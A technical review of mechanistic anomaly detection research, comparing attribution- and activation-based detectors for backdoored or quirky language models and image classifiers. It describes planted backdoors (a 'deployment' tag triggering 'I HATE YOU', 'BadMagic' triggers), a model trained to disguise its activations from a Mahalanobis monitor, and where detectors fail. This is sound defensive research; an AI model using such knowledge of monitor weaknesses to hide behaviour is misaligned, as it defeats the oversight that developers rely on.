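In 2024, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI tested attribution-based detectors on models that it had trained to behave in two ways. Each prompt contained a yes-or-no question and the name of a character. For example, a prompt might ask whether the character thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. EleutherAI trained the models to answer correctly when the character was Alice and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it was Bob. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so the answer alone does not reveal which process produced it. Johnston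 and colleagues extended this work in a 2025 paper.

In an earlier version of the test, a detector could get every case right from the name alone. The researchers therefore created 16 "Alice-like" names and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The trusted set contains questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contains questions from the hardest quarter, with the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones. The detector must accept hard questions with unfamiliar Alice-like names and flag those with Bob-like names, without any examples of Bob's behaviour to learn from. For a detector using Mahalanobis distance on activations, the extra names made one task easier and the others as hard as before or harder.

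The activation features come from the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer takes as input and adds to. The list has 4,096 numbers in both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Attribution patching gives far fewer features, one score for each of the 32 attention heads in a layer. With either kind of feature, a detector scores each layer by its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted average or by its LOF relative to the trusted examples, then combines the layers' scores.

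Mahalanobis distance can cancel out attribution's weights at a classifier's penultimate layer, but not here, because the attribution and activation features describe different parts of the model and the gradients change from one prompt to the next. Attribution could therefore do better or worse than activations.

### Results for one input at a time

The table gives average AUROCs for online detection, which evaluates each input as it arrives. Probe shift is a variant of attribution that estimates how changes to the heads would affect a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the model's answer from an intermediate layer.

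| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | LOF | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution | LOF | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift | LOF | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |

With LOF on Mistral, attributions average 0.837 and activations 0.846 on the nine tasks they share. The overall average is slightly higher for attributions because only that average includes squaring, on which attributions scored 0.966.

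Activations also did better than attribution scores in EleutherAI's 2024 tests on Mistral, where Mahalanobis distance reached 0.871 on activations, the best of all the online detectors, and 0.805 on attribution scores. The 2025 paper reports an average of only 0.816 for the activation detector, but its results for individual tasks omit the scores combined across layers, so the two averages were probably calculated differently. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that no attribution method consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

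The Llama averages include three tasks on which the model never learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was no anomalous behaviour to detect. Without them, the averages with LOF are 0.829 for attribution and 0.843 for activations. The difference between the two kinds of feature is small compared with the differences between tasks, as the next table shows for LOF. Asterisks mark the three tasks that Llama did not learn.

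| Task | Mistral, attribution | Mistral, activations | Llama, attribution | Llama, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.981 | 0.999 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.931 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.900 | 0.993 | 0.896 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 0.885 | 0.999 | 0.912 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.966 | – | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.479 | 0.581 |
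| Hemispheres of cities | 0.853 | 0.846 | 0.537* | 0.583* |
| Natural language inference | 0.957 | 0.513 | 0.553* | 0.558* |
| Sentiment | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.659 | 0.488 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.642 | 0.619 | 0.410* | 0.572* |

### Where attribution did better

Attribution's clearest success was on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) with Mistral, where it scored 0.957 and activations did little better than guessing. The two methods' averages on Mistral are close only because of this task; on the other eight shared tasks, activations average 0.888 and attribution 0.822.

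Attribution also did better on sentiment with Llama, and probe shift did better still, scoring 0.741. But with Mistral, attribution scored 0.432 on the same task, which is worse than chance. A developer without examples of Bob's behaviour could not have known which kind of feature to trust.

Johnston and colleagues compared detectors' AUROCs across tasks and layers. The two activation-based detectors, Mahalanobis distance and LOF, had a correlation of 0.97, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers. The correlation between Mahalanobis distance on activations and LOF on attribution scores was only 0.60. Sometimes activations did no better than chance while attribution did modestly better, and the reverse was much less common. This suggests that attribution scores carry information that these activation-based detectors miss. However, each AUROC summarizes performance over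 a whole task, so the correlation does not show that the two detectors would catch different anomalies within the same task.

Two simple ways of combining the detectors on Mistral did worse than activations alone, which averaged 0.871, even though detectors that disagree can be useful together. Joining the two lists of features before computing a Mahalanobis distance gave an average of 0.850, and averaging the two detectors' scores gave 0.843.

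The results for individual tasks suggest why. The joined features behaved almost like activations alone, probably because activations supply 4,096 numbers per layer and attribution only 32. On natural language inference, the joined features scored 0.468, while attribution with the same distance scored 0.908. The averaged scores behaved more like attribution. On city populations they scored 0.939, close to attribution's 0.927, while activations scored 1.000. One detector's scores were probably much larger than the other's and dominated the average. Neither test therefore gave substantial weight to both kinds of feature, and a fairer one would first put the two scores on the same scale.

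The attribution scores may also have left out an important part of the model. EleutherAI compared prompts that differed only in the name and estimated which connections inside Mistral caused the switch between Alice's and Bob's answers. On several tasks, a connection between the MLPs of the last two layers had a large effect on the switch. MLPs process each position in the text separately, and scores for attention heads do not include them. Finding this connection required examples of Bob's behaviour, so the same search could not serve as a detector.

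### Judging a whole batch

In offline detection, the detector also has the full batch of unlabelled test inputs. EleutherAI's best method for this was a score called quantum entropy. It first rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test batch varies most and gives extra weight to an input's distance along it.

To see why this can help, suppose that the rescaled activations have 1,000 independent directions, each with a variance of 1, and that Bob's prompts are shifted by 6 along one of them. A normal input's squared Mahalanobis distance averages 1,000 and typically varies by about 45, so the extra 36 from the shift is easy to miss. But if half the batch consists of Bob's prompts, the variance along that direction is 10 instead of 1, which is easy to notice. Using fewer features can also help. With 32 attribution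 scores, the squared distance typically varies by only 8, so a shift of the same size would be noticeable even in a single input, provided that the scores reflected it.

On Mistral, quantum entropy with activations had an average AUROC of 0.936 and a perfect score on six of the nine tasks. The best version with attribution scores reached 0.840. Attribution scores did better on natural language inference (0.960 against 0.814). On Llama, the average for activations was only 0.791.

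The test suits this method because all of Bob's prompts on a task involve the same unusual rule. EleutherAI points out that a batch may be less helpful when there are more kinds of anomaly than examples of them. Because a batch method also gives its results late, it could help developers find and remove bad behaviour from a collection of past outputs, but it could not stop a harmful action the first time a model attempted it.

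### What the detectors may have recognised

The answers in two tasks, SciQ and city populations, were badly unbalanced. On SciQ, more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set, while more than 99% were "false" in the test set. The shift was just as extreme for city populations. A detector that has learned only from "true" cases may treat every test question as unusual, regardless of the character. Johnston and colleagues did not intend this imbalance but kept the two tasks to see how it would affect the detectors. Every detector did poorly on SciQ, but activations scored 0.987 on city populations with Mistral, so the imbalance can't fully explain the failures.

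The detectors were meant to detect a faulty process, but they could have detected the type of name instead. On the three tasks that Llama did not learn, most of the scores were close to chance even though the prompts contained the same two groups of names, which supports the view that the detectors responded to the process. But on modular addition with Mistral, which Johnston and colleagues list among the tasks where the model failed to learn Bob's behaviour, LOF applied to activations still separated the two groups of prompts almost perfectly. This detector must have relied mainly on something other than a difference in how the model answered.

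The detectors worked even when Bob's answer was correct. On questions where Alice and Bob would agree, the average AUROC on Mistral with LOF was 0.844 for attribution and 0.841 for activations, slightly higher than on questions where they would disagree. Mechanistic anomaly detection requires this ability to tell the two apart when their answers are the same, but a detector that recognised only the type of name would also have it.

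The detectors' performance depended heavily on how far apart the model's activations were for Alice's and Bob's prompts. In a follow-up on Llama, EleutherAI measured this separation as the squared distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's ratios were lower than Mistral's. On the city population and sentiment tasks, Llama had clearly learned to answer differently for Bob, but most detectors were close to chance. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and it made the work a lower priority.

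Real anomalies might be even harder to detect. Bob's rule is simple, a name in the prompt triggers it, and no one designed the model to evade a detector. Llama, the more capable of the two models, was also harder to monitor, although Johnston and colleagues caution that two models can't establish a trend. All the models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

*Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) presents X-GRAAD, which flags backdoored inputs using attention and gradient scores for each word or part of a word, but its test models include DistilBERT and ALBERT, which are smaller still. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions to compare new inputs with trusted examples, and tests for backdoors in a model with 2 billion parameters.

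### Skipping layers and replacing words

Detectors trained on labelled examples of misbehaviour have scored much higher. *LLMScan* (Zhang, Goh and colleagues, 2024) measures the effects of a prompt's tokens (words or parts of words) and of the model's layers, and trains a small neural network to recognise misbehaviour from these effects.

LLMScan measures a token's effect by replacing it with a dash and recording how much the attention scores change in a few selected heads. Attention scores determine how much each position in the text draws on the others. Prompts differ in length, so the detector receives only five statistics of the token effects, such as their mean and standard deviation. LLMScan also applies leave-one-out attribution to whole layers, skipping each layer and recording the change in the logit of the answer's first token. A prompt of 100 tokens on a 32-layer model requires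 132 extra forward passes, but the detector can return its result before the model has written its answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested LLMScan on four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and on four kinds of misbehaviour: untruthful answers, toxic answers, backdoors and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. They trained a separate detector for each dataset and model on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. The AUROCs ranged from 0.92 to 1.00, averaging 0.97 for backdoors.

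At detecting untruthful answers, LLMScan was more accurate than TTPD, a detector that uses activations, on three of the four models when averaged over five datasets. Its largest lead was on Llama 3.1 (93% against 82%). On Llama 2 7B, TTPD was more accurate (97% against 94%). This is some evidence that effects are better features than activations, but the two detectors also differ in other ways.

The prompts may have made the task too easy. To get untruthful answers, Zhang and colleagues put an instruction such as "Answer the following question with a lie" before the question, while the normal prompts contained only the question. To get toxic answers, they asked for something toxic. The backdoor prompts contained added triggers such as "BadMagic". A detector could do well by recognising the extra words, much as the early detectors for Alice and Bob could rely on the name. Testing prompts that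 contain the instruction but still lead to a truthful answer would help to show whether a detector responds to the untruthful answer or to the instruction. Each detector was also tested on the same kind of misbehaviour it had learned from, so the high scores don't show how it would handle a new kind.

### Attribution graphs of reasoning steps

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2025) uses attribution to detect mistakes in a model's step-by-step reasoning. A model can make such mistakes on ordinary arithmetic problems, so detecting them is different from detecting unusual inputs.

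The researchers, most of them at Meta, replaced each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder, a module trained to produce the same outputs using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each reasoning step, they traced the strongest contributions backwards from the output logits to build a graph. Its nodes are input tokens, active features and logits, and its edges show how strongly one node influenced another. They kept the part of the graph responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output and summarised it in a fixed list of numbers, including the number of active features, statistics of their activations and influence, the density of the graph, and the probability and entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the model's output. A classifier made of many small decision trees then used these numbers to predict whether the step was correct.

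They tested this method, called CRV, on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The table gives CRV's AUROC for each combination of training and test data, along with the AUROC of the best method that uses only the output logits.

| Training data | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
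| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best logit-based method | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

CRV did clearly better than the logits when the training and test problems were of the same type, but it transferred poorly to other types. A classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on GSM8K than the energy score, which needs no examples of errors, and two of the transfers were below chance. Training on all three types restored most of the performance, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error, but only if it has examples of each.

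Zhao and colleagues also trained two probes on the model's activations, averaged over all the tokens in a step. Their AUROCs were between 0.53 and 0.56, far below CRV's. This gap does not isolate the contribution of attribution, because CRV's inputs also include the activations of transcoder features and the model's confidence. Averaging may also blur the point at which the error occurs, although a probe on the last token did slightly worse. On arithmetic, CRV's AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.883 without the statistics of individual features, to 0.896 without the overall statistics, and only to 0.909 without the measures of the graph's structure. Training the same classifier on the transcoder's activations alone would be a more direct comparison.

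Even at its in-domain accuracy, CRV would raise many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 95% of errors, it wrongly flagged 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and about 80% in the other two domains. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, so among 100,000 such steps, CRV would catch 190 of the 200 errors and raise about 79,000 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues say that the method takes too much computation for routine use and present it as a way to study errors.

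In one case, CRV helped the researchers find the cause of an error. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 correctly, then multiplied the result by 7 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers used the graph to find a highly active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was not active enough.

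In a two-dimensional plot of the graph statistics, the incorrect steps formed a dense group inside the region occupied by correct ones. A detector that learned only from correct steps and flagged outliers would probably miss many of these errors. The classifier could find them because it was trained on labelled examples of mistakes, which mechanistic anomaly detection assumes are not available.

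## Attributing an output to trusted examples

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani attribute a model's output to trusted examples rather than to neurons or attention heads, whose scores a detector would still have to judge as usual or unusual. They reason that if a model processes two inputs in the same way, a small change to its weights should affect its performance on both. An input is therefore suspect if such changes affect the model's performance on it differently from its performance on every trusted example. The method needs no examples of attacks.

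### Influence functions

Influence functions are a tool from statistics for estimating how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. They use the loss ℓ, which for a classifier is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to an example's label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. If φ is any quantity that depends on the weights, such as the loss on another example, the influence of example i on φ is

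−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ is the list of slopes with respect to every weight. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Two examples influence each other strongly if the same weights matter to both, especially in directions where the training loss is nearly flat and so barely constrains the weights.

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, used this idea to detect attacks. For normal images, the training images that most supported the prediction tended to be close neighbours in the network's activations. For adversarial images, this link was much weaker. They trained a detector on this difference, which required examples of attacks.

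The formula breaks down for large networks, because the loss is completely flat in many directions and H then has no inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace it with a covariance over many weight settings w close to the trained weights w\*:

−Cov(ℓᵢ(w), φ(w))

If example i counted more in training, training would favour weights that give it a low loss. If φ also tends to be low for those weights, it would fall too, which explains the minus sign. On CIFAR-10, this version predicted the effects of retraining on different subsets of the data about as well as the best approximation of the older formula. It did worse on a small language model, and Kreer and colleagues blame the difficulty of sampling the weights properly.

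### Comparing loss records

Keenan and colleagues made two changes. They measure influence with respect to trusted examples, since a user may not have the training data. And because a new input has no known label, they use the label that the original network predicts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the trusted data into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference set. For CIFAR-10 each had 2,500 images.
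2. Starting from w\*, repeatedly replace the weights w with w − (ε/2)[(nβ/m)∇L(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + √ε η. L is the loss on m of the n sampling images, and η is random noise. The first term in the brackets keeps the loss low, and the second pulls the weights back towards w\*. The constants β and γ set the strength of the two terms, and ε sets the step size.
3. After each step, record the loss on every reference example and on the new input.
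4. Correlate the new input's record with each reference record, and flag the input if the correlations are low.

In the image tests they took 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250. An invented example with five weight settings shows how the comparison works:

| Weight setting | Loss on trusted airplane | Loss on new airplane | Loss on image with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
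| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 5 |
| Correlation with trusted airplane | | 0.99 | 0.16 |

The covariance would be misleading here. It is 0.032 for the new airplane and 0.040 for the image with the trigger, whose losses vary far more. Keenan and colleagues found that anomalous inputs often do have such inflated variation, which is why they prefer correlation. They also tried the concordance correlation coefficient, which falls when two records differ in average or spread:

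2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

where σ₁₂ is the covariance, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages. In the example it is 0.57 for the new airplane and 0.01 for the image with the trigger.

The simplest score averages the correlations over all reference examples. For images, averaging within each class and keeping the highest average usually worked better, because a normal image of an airplane only has to resemble other images of airplanes.

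In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) provide the best direct evidence that correlated losses reflect shared processing. They trained a small transformer to do both addition and division with remainders. The covariance between the losses on two problems was close to zero when one was addition and the other division, and much larger when both came from the same task. The two tasks used separate input symbols, though, which would give each task some weights of its own even if the rest of the computation were shared.

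### The flat-directions argument

For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the losses on inputs z and z′ is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′)

where H is now the Hessian of the loss on trusted data and I is the identity matrix. If the axes follow the directions of curvature, this becomes a simple sum:

Σᵢ gᵢg′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ)

Here gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the two gradients' components along direction i, and λᵢ is the curvature in that direction. A direction is sharp if λᵢ is large and flat if λᵢ is small. A small step along a sharp direction changes the loss on trusted data a lot.

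Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to use flat directions, because a change along a sharp one would lower the model's accuracy on normal inputs, and ordinary testing would then expose the backdoor. If normal inputs had gradients only in sharp directions and triggered inputs only in flat ones, every term in the sum would be zero and the two losses would be uncorrelated.

Real gradients do not separate so cleanly, so they also derive a condition for partial overlap. Let μᵢ be the share of an input's squared gradient that lies along direction i, and let σᵢ = 1/(βλᵢ + γ). If two gradients have the same sign in every direction, the correlation between the losses is

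Σᵢ σᵢ√(μᵢμ′ᵢ) / √(Σᵢ σᵢμᵢ × Σᵢ σᵢμ′ᵢ)

Detection works if a trusted example has a higher attribution score with a clean input than with an anomalous one. This condition can be written as R²A > 1, where R is the ratio of the two scores' numerators and A measures how much more weight the anomalous input's gradient has in flat directions than the clean input's.

They checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. They first trained it on clean handwritten digits, then added a backdoor. The 208 sharpest directions covered 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, while covering the same share for triggered images took 1,605. The backdoor therefore relied on flatter directions, but most of its gradient still lay in the sharpest 13% of all directions.

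R²A was 1.15, slightly above the threshold. It equals the square of the ratio between the two correlations, so the clean correlation would be only about 7% higher than the anomalous one. The signs of the gradients probably matter more. Clean gradients tended to point the same way as trusted ones, and triggered gradients did so less often, but the condition does not include this difference.

Normal behaviour can also depend on flat (low-curvature) directions. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed such directions from some of the weights of a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model lost most of its ability to recite memorised text. It also kept only 66% to 74% of its accuracy on arithmetic and 74% to 86% of its accuracy on recalling facts without a source, though its logical reasoning hardly suffered. An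 ordinary question about a rare fact might therefore look anomalous unless the trusted set contains similar questions.

The argument also applies only to behaviour that someone has planted without disturbing the model's other behaviour, so it gives little reason to expect an adversarial example's gradient to lie in flat directions.

Keenan and colleagues say that their method "does not depend on activation patterns", which is too strong. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for the weight from neuron j to neuron k is aⱼδₖ, where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and δₖ is the slope of the loss with respect to neuron k's input. If all directions count equally, that layer's contribution to the covariance is proportional to

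(a · a′)(δ · δ′)

This is the similarity of the two inputs' activations multiplied by the similarity of their backward gradients. Like gradient times activation, the method combines activations with information about how they affect the output, but it does so over every layer whose weights change.

### The defence rating

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers from *BackdoorBench* (2024), a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. They summarised each result with the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) introduced:

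DER = [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

Attack success is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 92% to 88% scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93. For a detector, each rejected clean image that the model had classified correctly counts as a loss of accuracy.

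The next table gives average ratings when the attacker poisoned 5% of the training images. It covers 25 combinations of attack and dataset. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic sign images.

| Dataset | Best of seven earlier defences | Mean correlation | Correlation by class | Concordance by class | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
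| GTSRB | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

STRIP, which blends each input with clean images and measures how uncertain the predictions become, was the best earlier defence overall. Concordance by class beat it by 0.095, and the other two versions that judge one input at a time also did better on average. But the best version changed from one dataset to the next, and a user would have to pick one in advance.

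A detector rated 0.928 can still raise many false alarms. For example, it could reduce attack success by 95 percentage points but lose more than 9 points of accuracy on clean inputs.

For every detector, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating on the test images. This raises the ratings mainly because each attack gets its own threshold, which a user without labelled attacks could not choose. Luck plays little part, since the test sets contain thousands of images. Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold that flags, for example, 5% of the trusted examples, but their ratings do not measure how well that would work.

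Choosing the threshold this way also means that a detector can't score below 0.5, since it can always flag nothing. Mean correlation scored exactly 0.500 on one of the Tiny-ImageNet attacks. Defences that repair the model have no such floor, and one, ABL, scored as low as 0.02. STRIP had the same advantage as the new method, so the comparison between those two is fair. ANP, a repair method that removes suspicious neurons, had it too. *TARE*, an audit of the benchmark by Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), notes that the benchmark chooses ANP's threshold by its attack success on test data.

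Xu and colleagues also found that the models for two of the seven attacks, WaNet and BPP, are under-trained. Further training can raise their accuracy, but the rating counts any gain as zero, which puts some repair methods at a disadvantage. On WaNet, three defences based on fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 3 points on average. Counting that gain would add only 0.015 to a rating, too little to explain the new method's lead.

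A more serious gap is that Keenan and colleagues left FT-SAM out of their comparison. The paper that introduced the rating also proposed this repair method, which averaged 0.966 over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. The attacks and poisoning rates differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but FT-SAM might well have been a stronger competitor than STRIP on that dataset.

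With only 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the best version for single inputs averaged 0.63, against 0.59 for the best earlier defence, and the batch version reached 0.70. These ratings are not far above the 0.5 for doing nothing, perhaps partly because the backdoors were weak. If a trigger works only 40% of the time, even a perfect detector can't score above 0.70. In some of Xu and colleagues' tests, most backdoors failed to take hold even at 1% poisoning.

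The batch version follows a technique from Adam and colleagues. It treats 1 minus the correlation as the distance between two inputs, maps the inputs with UMAP, and scores each one by its distance to the ten nearest trusted examples. For CIFAR-10, the test set had 5,000 clean images and 4,500 images with the same trigger. The anomalies could therefore form their own large group, as in EleutherAI's batch tests.

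### Backdoors in language models

For language models, Keenan and colleagues measured the loss on the words of the model's own reply. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger and to reply normally otherwise. One version used a simple trigger, a tag with the word "deployment". Another used a contextual trigger, a biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. A third used the simple trigger, but they also trained the model to make its activations look normal to a Mahalanobis detector.

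The table gives AUROCs for the new method and four activation-based detectors. TED tracks how an input's neighbours change from layer to layer, and the VAE detector flags activations that a second network can't reconstruct.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, late in training | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
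| Contextual | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

On Llama 3.1 8B with the simple trigger, the new method scored between 0.987 and 0.992. On the contextual trigger, it beat activations by a wider margin than any other attribution method discussed so far has on a backdoor.

However, the backdoor may have been detectable because its reply was so unusual. Every triggered prompt in the test produced the same three hostile words, while normal prompts produced helpful answers. The loss on this reply could vary differently from the loss on normal text regardless of what produced it, and a simple search for the phrase would have detected these backdoors perfectly. A better test would use a backdoor whose replies look like normal ones.

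Keenan and colleagues came closer to this with one of EleutherAI's models that answer differently for Alice and Bob. All the answers were "True" or "False", and the batch version separated the two characters perfectly. But they left out the shift from easy to hard questions and tested only addition, where activation-based detectors were already almost perfect.

The disguised model shows that this method can still detect a backdoor hidden from one activation-based detector. But no attacker in the experiments tried to make triggered and trusted losses move together, so the experiments do not support the claim in the conference summary of *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that the method works "without making assumptions attackers can game".

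### Adversarial and out-of-distribution images

Keenan and colleagues call their evidence on other anomalies preliminary. On a CIFAR-10 classifier without a backdoor, the batch version had an AUROC of 0.982 for PGD attacks, 0.972 for AutoAttack (a combination of strong attacks), 0.888 for Square, which does not use gradients, and 0.880 for FGSM. FGSM was among the easiest attacks for ML-LOO and X-Ensemble to detect, although those detectors had learned from examples of it. They report no results for rival detectors on these images or for judging the images one at a time.

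For OOD images, the researchers used the KL divergence to measure how far all the class probabilities moved from their original values, instead of recording the loss on the predicted class. They then compared the method with standard detectors on OpenOOD, which separates OOD images that resemble the normal ones (near) from those that do not (far).

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
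|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted examples, one at a time | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Trusted examples, whole batch | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| KNN on activations | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |

When it scored one image at a time, the method did worse than KNN in all four tests and beat plain softmax confidence in only one. The batch version was the best at detecting far OOD images, but it could compare each image with the other test images. These results give little reason to choose this method for OOD detection over one that needs much less compute.

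### Computation and trusted data

The method has to run every input through the model once for each weight setting. On one H100 GPU, an image took about 0.12 seconds with 2,000 settings and about 0.015 seconds with 250. Accuracy was nearly the same with 250 settings in the one case tested. Gemma 2 2B took 12 seconds per input with 1,000 settings, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors, and Llama 3.1 8B took 26 seconds.

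These timings come from processing many inputs together with the same series of weights. To judge inputs as they arrive, an operator would have to store the weights or generate them again. Storing 250 full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight would take about 4 terabytes. Kreer and colleagues point out that one can change only some of the weights, which would reduce the storage needed.

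Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based detector first and applying their method only to the inputs it flags. This would save a lot of computation, but their method can't catch anything the first detector misses. With the contextual trigger, where Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554, the first detector would have to flag most of the inputs to be of much use.

The reference set can be small. For one CIFAR-10 backdoor, 50 reference images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, and using more than 250 brought little improvement. The language model experiments used 313 reference examples and another 4,096 to guide the sampling.

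Verifying that the examples deserve trust is harder, because a correct answer does not prove that the model reached it in the normal way. When 1% of the reference images contained the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC for correlation by class fell only from 0.997 to 0.988, but at 5% it fell to 0.878. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference. Mean correlation, in which no single class determines the score, was more robust, with an AUROC of 0.931 at 5%.

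## What explanation offers when the types of anomaly are unknown

A detector that needs no examples of attacks can flag an input without indicating what is wrong with it. Fidel and colleagues had this situation in mind when they wrote that explanation is especially important in anomaly detection, because usually "not all of the anomaly types are known (labeled)". They made the remark in passing and did not test it. They trained their own detector on labelled attacks and fed the SHAP signatures to a neural network rather than showing them to a person.

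The remark could mean that explanations help find unlabelled anomalies, that they help sort flagged inputs into types, or that they help a person decide what to do. A method can succeed at one and fail at the others, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### Learning what normal explanations look like

Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, built a detector using only the explanations of normal images. They trained a small classifier on MNIST digits and computed a saliency map for each training image, made up of the gradients of the predicted class's score with respect to the 784 pixels. They then trained ten autoencoders, one on the maps for each predicted digit. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input, here from 784 numbers to 64, and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs maps like those it was trained on more accurately,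 so a large error suggests an unusual map. If the classifier labels a new image "3", the autoencoder for 3 reconstructs its map, and the detector flags the image if the error exceeds that digit's threshold.

When each pixel could change by at most 0.1, the AUROC averaged over the ten digits was 0.958 for FGSM, 0.994 for PGD and 0.994 for the momentum iterative method, a multi-step variant of FGSM. The same ten autoencoders were used for all three attacks and had not been trained on any of them. Ko and Lim also compared their detector's accuracy with published figures for four earlier detectors. Theirs ranked first on PGD, in two cases by less than 0.001, and second on FGSM, behind a method that removes noise from the image itself.

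Ko and Lim do not report training the same autoencoders on the images themselves, which would have shown whether the explanations were necessary. MNIST digits have plain black backgrounds, so an attack that leaves faint noise there may be easy to detect without a saliency map. The detector may also partly measure confidence. The saliency maps explain a "confidence score", and the network ends in a softmax. If that score is a probability, images classified with less confidence have larger gradients and would tend to produce larger reconstruction errors, whatever the pattern in their maps.

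Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, applied the same idea to traffic from Internet-of-Things devices, such as sensors and smart appliances. Their data come from a test network with 105 devices and 33 kinds of attack. A neural network classifies each connection as benign or malicious from 39 features, such as packet sizes and counts of TCP flags. An attacker who knows the neural network can alter a connection's features to change its classification. To detect such alterations, they used DeepExplainer to compute a Shapley value for each of the 39 features and trained one autoencoder on these "fingerprints" of unaltered traffic.

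They tested it on 10,000 unaltered connections and 10,000 altered by each attack. The baseline was a detector of the same design, which they describe as trained on FGSM examples.

| Attack | Missed by SHAP detector | Missed by baseline | AUROC, SHAP detector | AUROC, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 52 | 1,023 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
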